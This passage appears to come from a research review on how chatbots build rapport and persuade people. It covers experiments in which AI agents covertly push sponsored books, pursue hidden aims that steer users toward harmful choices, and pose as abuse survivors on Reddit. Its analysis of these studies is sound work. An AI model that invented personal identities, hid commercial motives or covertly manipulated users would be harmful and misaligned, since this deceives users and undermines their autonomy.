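On the last day, the researchers tested participants for blind trust. The model suggested unusual uses for a household item, some plausible and some impossible, and participants believed part of their bonus depended on submitting only plausible ones. People whose model had remembered them, or had their profile, accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others.

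Participants with the remembering model accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions (d = 0.17, p = 0.027). The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, rapport probably doesn't explain it, because these participants felt no closer to their model than the other groups did to theirs. It also isn't clearly harmful, since the task required participants to accept plausible suggestions.

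These results don't show that closeness has no effect on judgement. Akbulut and colleagues compared groups that were equally close to the model, and gave everyone the task only once, at the end, so they had no results from before closeness had grown. Giving half the participants the task on the first day would be a better test.

### A request after a week of friendship

In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend or court a victim over weeks of messages, then steer them into fake investments. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could build the trust that such scams depend on.

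In one study, 22 participants each exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One was a human operator and the other an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both played an assigned character and kept the conversation platonic. Participants believed that both were people. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI's request succeeded with 46% of participants and the human's with 18%.

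Participants also trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and was not significant for perceived reliability. They sent the AI most of their messages, and some described it as a good listener. A few had doubts during the week, but the researchers revealed only afterwards that one partner was an AI. When participants were then asked which one it was, 20 of the 22 chose correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret odd moments once they know to look for an AI.

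This is the only one of these experiments in which people did something outside the conversation because a machine they felt close to had asked. But only about 10 of the 22 people installed the AI's app, and about 4 installed the human's. Because everyone received both requests, a proper test depends on how many people installed one app and not the other, which can't be worked out from the published percentages. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. With any less overlap, the difference is not significant. Another ten people dropped out, mainly for lack of time or interest, so the remaining group may have been more willing.

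The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app. Some people may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners were university employees who had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have far more practice, so the result doesn't show that an AI would outperform them. Installing a free app is also much less risky than sending money.

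The experiment's biggest gap on rapport is the lack of a baseline. No one received the request from a stranger on the first day, so the experiment can't show how many of the ten installed the app because of the week of friendly messages and how many might have installed it anyway. The researchers also don't report whether the participants who trusted a partner most were the ones who installed its app.

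## How rapport compares with information, argument and sales talk

Chatbots can be very persuasive without befriending the user, so the effect of rapport is hard to judge unless we know how well they persuade with facts, arguments and sales talk in a first conversation.

### Facts and stories in politics

The largest comparison is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

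The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic one was "Be as persuasive as you can". Others named a strategy, such as giving facts and evidence, telling stories, or moral reframing (connecting a position to the listener's moral values). The strategy closest to rapport was deep canvassing, in which campaigners on doorsteps listen without judging and often swap personal stories with the voter.

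Models told to give facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, which set no particular strategy. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 points, so storytelling was at least 0.9 points less persuasive than information. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, the strategy most like building a relationship, both did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

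This doesn't show that deep canvassing fails when people do it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such strategies may work less well when an AI uses them, for example because people find it less empathic. Unlike a canvasser, a model also has no true story of its own to tell, so it has to invent one or do without. Conversations also ended after ten turns at most, so a model that spent its first few messages asking questions may have had less room for arguments.

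Several other changes affected persuasion in the same experiments:

| Change | Extra effect on attitudes (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Picking the reply that a trained model predicts will persuade most, for open-source models | 2.3 |
| The same method for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
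| Training the model with ten times more computing power | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

Rapport may partly explain why conversations are more persuasive than written messages. But a conversation also lets the model answer objections and make more claims, and the experiments don't separate these explanations.

People who feel close to a chatbot tend to tell it more, and it could use what it learns to persuade them. In these experiments, information about the user made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. However, that information covered people's political views, their reasons for them and details such as age and gender, not the worries that someone might share with a companion chatbot.

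### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues think that models persuade mainly by making many factual claims. They counted every fact-checkable claim and found that instructions that produced more claims tended to persuade more. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of attitude change. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% for models that had gone through a commercial developer's own training.

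The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so the claims may not account for the whole effect. A model instructed to sound well informed may also write longer or more confident replies. Still, the explanation fits several independent comparisons, including the one between training methods.

"Information" in this sense doesn't have to be true. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but accuracy fell when the models were instructed to be informative. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information instruction and 78% under the others. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), while the average condition had 5.6 claims,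 about one of them inaccurate (16%).

The false claims seem to have been more a by-product of trying to supply as many facts as possible than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

### Selling books

People's political attitudes may respond differently from their shopping choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, so the experiment measured behaviour, though the book cost them nothing.

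The software randomly marked a fifth of the books shown as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search engine and others a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot only listed the sponsored book first, with its standard description. The other three had instructions to persuade people to choose it. One of them hid the sponsorship, with no limit on how hard it could push the book. With the second, participants saw a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on the book. The third also had to hide that it was persuading anyone.

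After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them which books had been sponsored and let them decide again.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book | Change after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33% | −1 point |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30% | −3 points |
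| Persuasion, sponsorship hidden | 61.2% | 17.9% | 38% | −5 points |
| Persuasion, warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | 39% | −5 points |
| Covert persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38% | −5 points |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Listing the book first in a chat raised this to 26.8%, which was not significantly higher than the rate with the search engine. Conversation alone therefore had little effect, but telling the chatbot to persuade people more than doubled the rate.

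People rated all the chatbots as a better experience than the search engine, but they were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it. Similarly, in several of the film experiments, enjoying the chatbot did not make people think better of their choice.

Only 22% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot pushed hard without a label, and 15% when it was covert. Those who did notice were usually right about which books it had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as favoured that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

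The survey asked whether the recommendations were biased, so the score of 35% in the labelled version doesn't mean that most people missed the label. Someone might notice a clearly marked advertisement without calling it biased. The label's effect on choices is uncertain. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4.

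Salvi and colleagues seem to go too far when they take the similar rates of keeping the book as a sign that the chatbot genuinely convinced people. In every group, more than 60% of people gave up their book for a dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. Most of them can't have cared much about their choice, which probably made them easier to influence. The sponsored book was also picked at random from the five that best matched the user's request, so users usually lost little by choosing it. Fewer people might keep a sponsored book that suited them less.

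Learning the truth reduced the share of people in the persuasion groups who kept their book by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in eight of those who had first kept it. The drop was just as large in the group that had seen the labels.

### How the chatbots sold them

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' descriptions of books into eleven tactics, six that praised a book and five that disparaged it. When a chatbot didn't have to conceal its persuasion, it praised nearly every sponsored book in superlatives or emotional language. It often linked the book to the user's tastes, and sometimes claimed critical acclaim that nothing in the catalogue supported. It also warned about the other books or described them briefly and flatly.

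Presenting the other books unfavorably seems to have mattered most. People were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book if the chatbot warned them about every other book but not that one than if it treated all the books alike. Flat descriptions of the other books were associated with a 19-point increase, and links to the user's tastes with a 12-point increase. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics, and hesitant users might have both prompted more warnings and been easier to persuade.

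Unlike the chatbots in the political experiments, the book chatbots did not rely on analytical language, and they used less of it for sponsored books than for others. Linking a book to someone's tastes was also more strongly associated with success than using personal information was in the political experiments. This is probably because a taste for slow-burning thrillers is a good reason to choose a thriller, while someone's age and party are not reasons to support a policy.

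None of the eleven tactics covers rapport or chatbots claiming to have read the book. The researchers analysed only the book descriptions, so they would have missed any friendly conversation around them. A social explanation such as "I couldn't put it down" would probably have counted as emotional praise. But the researchers built their list by reading conversations and grouping what they found, so frequent claims of this kind would probably have had their own category. The chatbots sold books very effectively without instructions to build rapport, though the data can't show whether a few personal remarks helped.

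### Advisers that are always wrong

A chatbot that people know well might persuade them because they have learned to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested how such trust develops. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. The adviser's first four answers established its track record, and in the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant.

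In the first experiment, people learned the correct answer after each conversation with a language model. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, 95% of people adopted the model's answer if it had been right on all of the first four questions, and 80% did if it had been right on two. When the model had been wrong on all four, 61% still adopted its answer, even though participants rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7.

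In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and the model's track record made almost no difference. The model that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of people, compared with 90% for the one that had always been right.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the adviser had the harder task of arguing against an answer that the student had got right and felt very sure of. Some students discussed the question with a language model, while others only saw an AI assistant's hint, which named an answer without giving reasons. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

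| Earlier advice | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Conversations persuaded 42% of students, and hints persuaded 17%. The hints had neither arguments nor rapport, so either or both could explain the gap. A better test of rapport is whether an adviser's good record helps more in conversation, where people get to know the adviser, than with hints, where they don't. With feedback, a good record multiplied the odds of success by about 8 in conversation and by about 5 for hints. That difference was not significant (p = 0.57), although a secondary measure based on changes in confidence just reached significance (p = 0.049). Jones and colleagues therefore found no solid evidence that getting to know the adviser increased the effect of a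 good record.

### Human advisers and flattery

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants told to argue for a given answer. People ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the model and 65% of those with humans. Among people who disagreed with the adviser in the first conversation, the model persuaded 83% and the humans 50%. The model therefore had its advantage before anyone could have got to know it. The advantage also did not depend on passing as human, because 94% of the people who talked to the model recognised it as an AI.

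The humans also gained little from further contact. They persuaded 51% of people in the last conversation, even when all their earlier answers had been right. But they were strangers who often didn't understand the questions they were arguing about, so we can't infer much from them about how persuasive a knowledgeable friend would be. The model's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. These differences suggest that the model was more persuasive mostly because its messages contained more content.

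Jones and colleagues used another language model to label the tactics in all the conversations, and found that one social tactic, flattery, predicted success even after they accounted for other tactics. When a model flattered someone in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times higher, after controlling for features of the person's opening message. Flattery wasn't randomly assigned, though, so the model may have flattered people who already seemed receptive. GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

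Personal engagement, such as asking about someone's life, appeared in only 8% of conversations. Its link with success was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tactics tested, but there were too few of these conversations to rule out a useful effect. The researchers did not categorize the adviser's own disclosures separately.

### Persuading without working out what someone thinks

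A good listener might persuade people by learning what they know and want, then choosing arguments to match. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model needs to do this to persuade people. A persuader had to get someone to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts about the policies and withholding others. Which facts would work depended on what that person already knew and valued.

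In the first experiment, persuaders tried to convince a simple program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when the researchers gave it the program's knowledge and preferences, but no better than chance when it had to find these out itself. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. But when the target was a person, either playing an assigned role or expressing their own views, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, significantly so when it had been given this information about the person.

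So a model can be persuasive without being good at finding out what someone thinks. Moore and colleagues suggest that the model may use rhetoric that works on people but not on a program. If so, the way a message is phrased would have some effect beyond its facts. But people may also have been more cooperative than the program, which answered questions and never volunteered anything. The experiments don't separate the effects of rhetoric and cooperation, and neither is the same as rapport.

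### What rapport could still add

These results show that chatbots can persuade people without rapport. They don't show whether rapport would add anything, because none of the experiments randomly varied whether the chatbot talked about itself. Hackenburg and colleagues could have detected even a small effect by adding an instruction to share personal experiences. Their confidence interval for the information instruction extended about 0.45 points either side of the estimate. With that precision, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.65 points between the added instruction and the basic one.

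The conversations were also short. The political ones took about nine minutes, and those in the first wrong-adviser experiment averaged just over one minute. But in Akbulut and colleagues' study of relationship advice, closeness was still growing on the fifth day. Experiments that end within an hour don't measure what happens after months with a companion chatbot.

Rapport may matter more when a chatbot asks for a favour or suggests how to spend an evening than when it discusses a political issue or a physics question, because there are fewer facts to argue from in the first case. The app experiment by Gressel and colleagues is closer to that case, but it did not include a request from a stranger for comparison.

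The biggest gap in the evidence is that researchers paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot at length and in depth in everyday life. Rapport could increase a chatbot's influence by bringing people back, even if it made each conversation no more persuasive. In Jeong and Jung's test on a commercial platform, social remarks by AI characters led users to chat more, which gives some reason to expect this effect.

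An experiment that pays everyone to talk to a chatbot can rank chatbots in the wrong order, because it doesn't measure how many people would choose to talk to each one. Suppose, hypothetically, that an informative chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 10 points, but only one person in ten talks to it. Its average effect across everyone who could have used it is 1 point. A friendlier chatbot that moves people by only 5 points, but that four in ten people talk to, has an average effect of 2 points. The experiment would still rank the informative chatbot higher.

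## When personal influence becomes deception or manipulation

A friendly chatbot may have more influence on people just because they keep coming back to it. That isn't wrong in itself, since people also return to a doctor or bookseller they like. Critics of chatbots that make personal remarks have three separate complaints: that the chatbot says something false about itself, that it changes what people do without engaging their judgement, and that it serves someone else's interest, such as a seller's. These problems can occur separately. For example, a chatbot that never lies about itself may still steer every customer to the most expensive product.

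### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence has to be hidden, which rules out open threats and honest arguments. It also has to exploit a weakness, so keeping quiet about something isn't enough. Manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to autonomy, people's ability to run their own lives by their own reasons.

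In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which skips that process by deceiving them.

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has to be hidden, because a guilt trip can work on someone who recognizes it. On a rival account, manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator uses whatever works without caring whether it shows the other person a good reason to act.

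The two accounts can conflict. SARA, a chatbot character that discussed films, chose its opinions at random, so it claimed to have enjoyed films whether or not this gave the user any information. This is clearly careless influence. It is less clear that SARA's designers were exploiting a weakness, since they wanted to imitate how people talk about films and had nothing to sell.

### "I loved that film"

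Suppose a chatbot says "I loved that film", and the user rents it. The operator may earn a commission on the rental, with or without telling the user.

| What the chatbot says | Commission | False claim about itself? | What the user doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I loved that film" | None | Yes | Possibly that it never watched the film |
| "I loved that film" | Hidden | Yes | The same, and that the operator profits |
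| "I loved that film" | Disclosed | Yes | Possibly that it never watched the film |
| "Many viewers loved it" (true) | Hidden | No | That the operator profits |

The commission has no bearing on whether the chatbot watched the film. Whether "I loved that film" deceives users depends on how they interpret it. Users who take it to mean "people with your taste rate this highly" don't falsely believe that the chatbot watched the film, but they are still misled if it had no evidence that people with their taste rate the film highly.

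Whether the remark bypasses the user's judgement depends on how it works. A user who thinks, "It watched the film and liked it, so the film is probably good," is reasoning in an ordinary way from a false premise, so the problem is deception. Another user may agree to the film just because the chatbot has started to feel like a friend, in which case the remark worked without giving a reason. The definition by Susser and colleagues could cover both users if they don't notice what is happening and the remark exploits a weakness, such as the habit of treating anything that talks as a social partner.

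A hidden commission greatly strengthens the case that a recommendation is manipulative, because most people would discount praise from someone who profits from it, and hiding the commission removes that reason for doubt. The film may still be a good one, and in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues the sponsored titles usually suited the person's request, but the user would have wanted to know about the commission.

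The complaints also call for separate remedies: disclosing the commission, and replacing the false claim with "many viewers loved it."

An operator that earns no commission can still gain from keeping users talking. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, Microsoft's developers judged their social chatbot Xiaoice partly by how many turns a conversation lasted, while the companion chatbot Replika asks users whether they feel better, the same or worse afterwards. By Xiaoice's measure, a chatbot's claim that "I loved that film" succeeds if it keeps the user talking, even if the user doesn't rent the film.

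Language models invent a personal past without being scripted to, so it may be that nobody planned the remark or meant to exploit anyone. The careless-influence account handles this case better than accounts that require intent. An operator that notices the invented stories, sees that they raise ratings and leaves them in has stopped caring whether they give users good reasons.

### Characters with a life story

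Designers of virtual characters disagreed about giving them invented life stories long before language models. Bickmore, Schulman and Yin (2009), in *Engagement vs. Deceit*, tested the practice with an animated exercise coach that talked every day with 26 adults aged 54 to 67, for about four weeks on average. The coach told half of them stories about its own life and told the other half the same stories about a friend who was also an exercise counsellor, with little changed except the pronouns.

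People who heard the first-person stories enjoyed them more and were more likely to talk to the coach on any given day. They did not find the coach more dishonest. After the first conversation, the average dishonesty rating across both groups was 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the people who heard the stories about the friend walked significantly more.

The dishonesty result supports invented autobiography less than it appears to. The friend was invented too, so both groups heard fiction, and nobody rated a coach that told the truth. A low dishonesty rating could mean either that people enjoyed the stories as fiction or that they believed them, since a successful deception doesn't arouse suspicion. With 13 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a sizeable difference.

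Some users ask a chatbot to pretend it has a human life. One person who had used an earlier coach from Bickmore's research wished it would "imitate a real person's life" instead of saying that it was limited to its box. A chatbot does not deceive users by giving them a fiction they asked for.

*What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?* (Gilani, Sheetz and colleagues, 2016) compared human life stories with openly artificial ones. Its 60 participants swapped stories with two male characters, one that talked about himself and one that talked about people he knew. When asked about meeting a celebrity, the human version of the first character described queuing with a new football for an autograph from the American football player Hines Ward. The artificial version said it had talked to Ward and had the conversation logs, but couldn't get an autograph.

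Participants felt slightly more rapport with the character that talked about himself (3.61 against 3.42 out of 5, p = 0.08), and this advantage appeared only when the characters had human life stories. They also found him more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.55, p = 0.02), with no sign that it mattered whether his life story was human or artificial. Overall, an artificial life story did not significantly reduce rapport. This is encouraging for designers who want characters to be open about being machines, but only 20 people met the artificial characters. The researchers also tested 30 personality ratings, including trustworthiness, without correcting for the number of tests.

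Gilani and colleagues cite a similar result for a robot exercise coach. Giving it the backstory of a traveller from another planet or of a robot made no difference to users' ratings or activity levels.

An openly artificial story can still be false. The character's chat with Ward may be as fictional as the queue for the autograph, but it doesn't mislead anyone about what kind of thing they are talking to.

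### False identities on Reddit

The people in those experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers had introduced them to the system first. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an unannounced experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers posted AI-written replies from ordinary-looking accounts.

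*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous summary, describes the method. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model chose one through a knockout tournament, and the account posted it after a delay of about 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, they also received a profile of its writer (gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics), which a separate model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

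| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the person | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The gap between AI and humans is large, but the two aren't directly comparable. Each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure includes hasty comments. The researchers also commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that their writers or others later deleted, which left 478. If people whose minds had changed were less likely to delete their posts, this would have inflated the AI's success rate. Still, the version with a profile did better than about 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders. The profile itself, the most intrusive part of the experiment, seems to have added almost nothing to the AI's persuasiveness.

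Many of the replies claimed personal experience. *META*, the moderators' announcement to the forum (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care abroad. One comment described in detail, in the first person, being sexually abused at 15.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed 1,532 of the comments. They found that 43% contained a first-person identity claim, 65% an appeal to first-hand experience and 75% a reference to outside sources. A language model labelled the comments, though the researchers checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors.

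None of this shows that the false identities changed anyone's mind, because the Zurich team did not assign them at random and the public archive doesn't record which version produced which comment. The replies may have succeeded mostly through their arguments, as chatbots did in the large political experiments.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum in late April. In their message, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but said the subject was too important to leave unstudied. They pointed out that people on the forum ask for opposing arguments, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, they also argued that none of the comments advocated harmful positions.

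Critics objected mainly to the lack of consent. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, worried that members would no longer trust that they were debating people. The moderators said the researchers had switched from the arguments the ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again. They also noted that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone.

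404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the profiling model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

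The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but it told the moderators that the risks had been minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

The complaint about falsehood applies most clearly of the three. The forum's members had asked for persuasion, and the researchers had nothing to gain from either side winning an argument. But readers give weight to a survivor's view of abuse because the survivor lived through it, and they can't check that experience the way they could check a statistic. Saying that no comment advocated a harmful position doesn't answer this complaint, which is about how people were persuaded rather than what they came to believe.

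### A hidden aim without an invented life

An AI can also steer people toward bad choices while saying almost nothing about itself. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an agent running on GPT-4o. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that probably didn't exist or a plan to avoid the problem. Participants rated all four options before and after talking to the agent for at least ten turns.

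The neutral agent had instructions to help the user. The manipulative agent had a hidden target. It earned 100 points for getting the user to prefer one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same target plus a list of psychological tactics, including charm, guilt trips and false urgency. All three had information about the user's personality traits.

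| Decision | Agent | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Purchase | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Purchase | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problem | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional problem | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional problem | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

So the hidden aim raised harmful switches by about 30 percentage points for both kinds of decision. (The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the first two purchase figures. The table follows the results section, whose figures match the published effect size of 0.68. The abstract's would give about 0.54.)

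Giving the agent a list of tactics made no difference to how often people switched, but the agent without the list was also free to be charming, so the result doesn't show that charm is useless. Fabrication seems to have played a small part. The agent with the list used fabricated information in 3.9% of its replies about purchases and 1.9% of those about emotional problems. It more often tried to make the user feel good or changed the subject.

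Few participants seem to have noticed the manipulation. Most found the manipulative agents helpful, and in comments on their purchases, only 13% of those with the plain manipulative agent and 29% of those with the agent that had tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. But Sabour and colleagues didn't ask directly whether participants had noticed one. They also had no agent that admitted its aim, so the experiment shows what an agent with a harmful aim can do, but not how much hiding that aim contributed. The participants had no money or real friendship at stake, and they chose between unnamed products they knew only from short descriptions.

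Hidden influence looks much weaker in ordinary use. Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, it secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. If the study's three groups were of similar size, the smaller effect would be hard to tell from zero.

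Kalla's result is also some evidence that weeks of familiarity do not make a chatbot's hidden opinions powerful. But its scope is limited because people rarely bring up economic policy with a chatbot. By contrast, every request for a film or a fitness tracker gives a chatbot with a hidden commission a chance to influence the choice.

### If users know it is a machine

A common defence of chatbots' invented personal stories is that they fool nobody, because everyone knows chatbots don't go to the cinema, just as everyone knows an actor playing a prince isn't one.

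When true, this is a fair answer to the complaint about falsehood, and the exercise coach's low dishonesty ratings fit it. But Aylett (2023), in *Embodied conversational agents*, contrasts Bickmore's conclusion that users may not mind the pretence with a warning from Fisk, a speaker at a 2022 robotics conference. Fisk thought it dangerous to promote robots as companions capable of "meaningful" interactions, because robots cannot have emotions. Aylett also asks whether it matters that some users are vulnerable, or that the character is encouraging them to disclose something sensitive.

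Knowing that the speaker is a machine also doesn't protect people from its influence. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model instructed to argue against their view wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI considered its opinions fixed and saw little point in arguing, so they argued back less and were more persuaded as a result.

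In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, labeling a partner as an AI made people feel less close to it. Together with Tomaino's result, this suggests that knowing a partner is an AI can both weaken rapport and lower resistance. Tomaino did not vary self-disclosure, so it is unclear whether people also leave an obviously invented story unchallenged.

The defence would be easy to test by having a chatbot tell users at the start that its personal stories are made up, and then tell the stories anyway. If the stories stopped working, users had believed them. If they worked as well as before, users had presumably been treating them as fiction, or the stories work even on people who know they are made up.

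### If human sellers do the same

Shop assistants also claim to love products they have never tried. If we tolerate that, holding a chatbot to a higher standard may seem unfair.

A shop assistant who lies about having seen a film also deceives the customer, so comparing a chatbot to one shows at most that the chatbot is no worse. A human seller may also have really seen the film, and the customer can check by asking about the ending, but a chatbot can describe the ending of a film it never watched. Sabour and colleagues add that shoppers expect an advertiser to be biased but tend to see an AI assistant's recommendations as impartial. They also argue that companies can pass off an assistant's false claims as technical errors, which an advertiser can't easily do.

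AI systems may also be more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional persuaders and competitive debaters, including champions. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose the issue, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In a test with real money, it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. A sales practice that does little harm in one shop could do more harm when a more persuasive AI uses it in millions of conversations at once.

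The AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster, so it doesn't show that machines are better at befriending people. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The donations also went to a charity, so the result is better evidence of how effective the AI was than of whether it left anyone worse off.

### If rapport is good for people's health

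The most appealing defence of rapport-based influence is that a likeable coach helps people do what they already want to do. The chatbot is then working for the user, which answers the objection that it uses rapport to serve someone else's interest.

Virtual coaches can get people to walk more. Northeastern University's *The new fitness coach might not have a body* reports on Carmen, a virtual coach for older adults that Bickmore helped create. Carmen's users increased their walking by 154 minutes a week, compared with 132 minutes for people with a human coach. *These apps were made for walking*, also from Northeastern, reports that users of a virtual coach in an earlier study walked eight times as much as a control group.

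Both studies tested a whole coaching programme, with goals, feedback and advice on setbacks. Neither compared a warm coach with a businesslike one, so they can't show how much rapport contributed, let alone an invented life story.

Experiments that varied the coach's manner are less encouraging. In a month-long trial with 101 people, Bickmore's team had an exercise coach called Laura use small talk, empathy and friendly gestures with only some users. Those users formed a stronger bond with her but didn't talk to her more often or stay in the programme longer. In another experiment, 24 older adults used a coach more when it varied its wording and surroundings, but they walked less. Users who heard the first-person life stories also came back more often but walked less.

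Bickmore's team suggested that people may take a more entertaining coach less seriously. The samples were small, and the group that heard about the friend may have included keener walkers. Still, the available evidence suggests that giving a coach an invented past leads people to exercise less, not more.

People can object to a lie even if it clearly benefits their health. A coach also doesn't need to lie, because the stories associated with more walking were about someone else. A coach could tell such stories truthfully by using the experiences of real people who had agreed to share them.

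## What users can lose: private data, sound advice and independence

Deceiving people can wrong them even if they lose nothing by it. But someone who grows close to a chatbot may also lose something concrete, such as private information, accurate advice or the freedom to stop using it. Researchers have shown some of these losses in experiments, inferred others from related results, and raised the rest only as concerns.

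### Private data

Unlike a friend, a chatbot risks nothing when it trades disclosures with a user, because it can always make up another story about itself. The user's answers are usually true, and the operator can store them. Anyone who wants personal data can therefore use a chatbot's invented disclosures to encourage users to share it.

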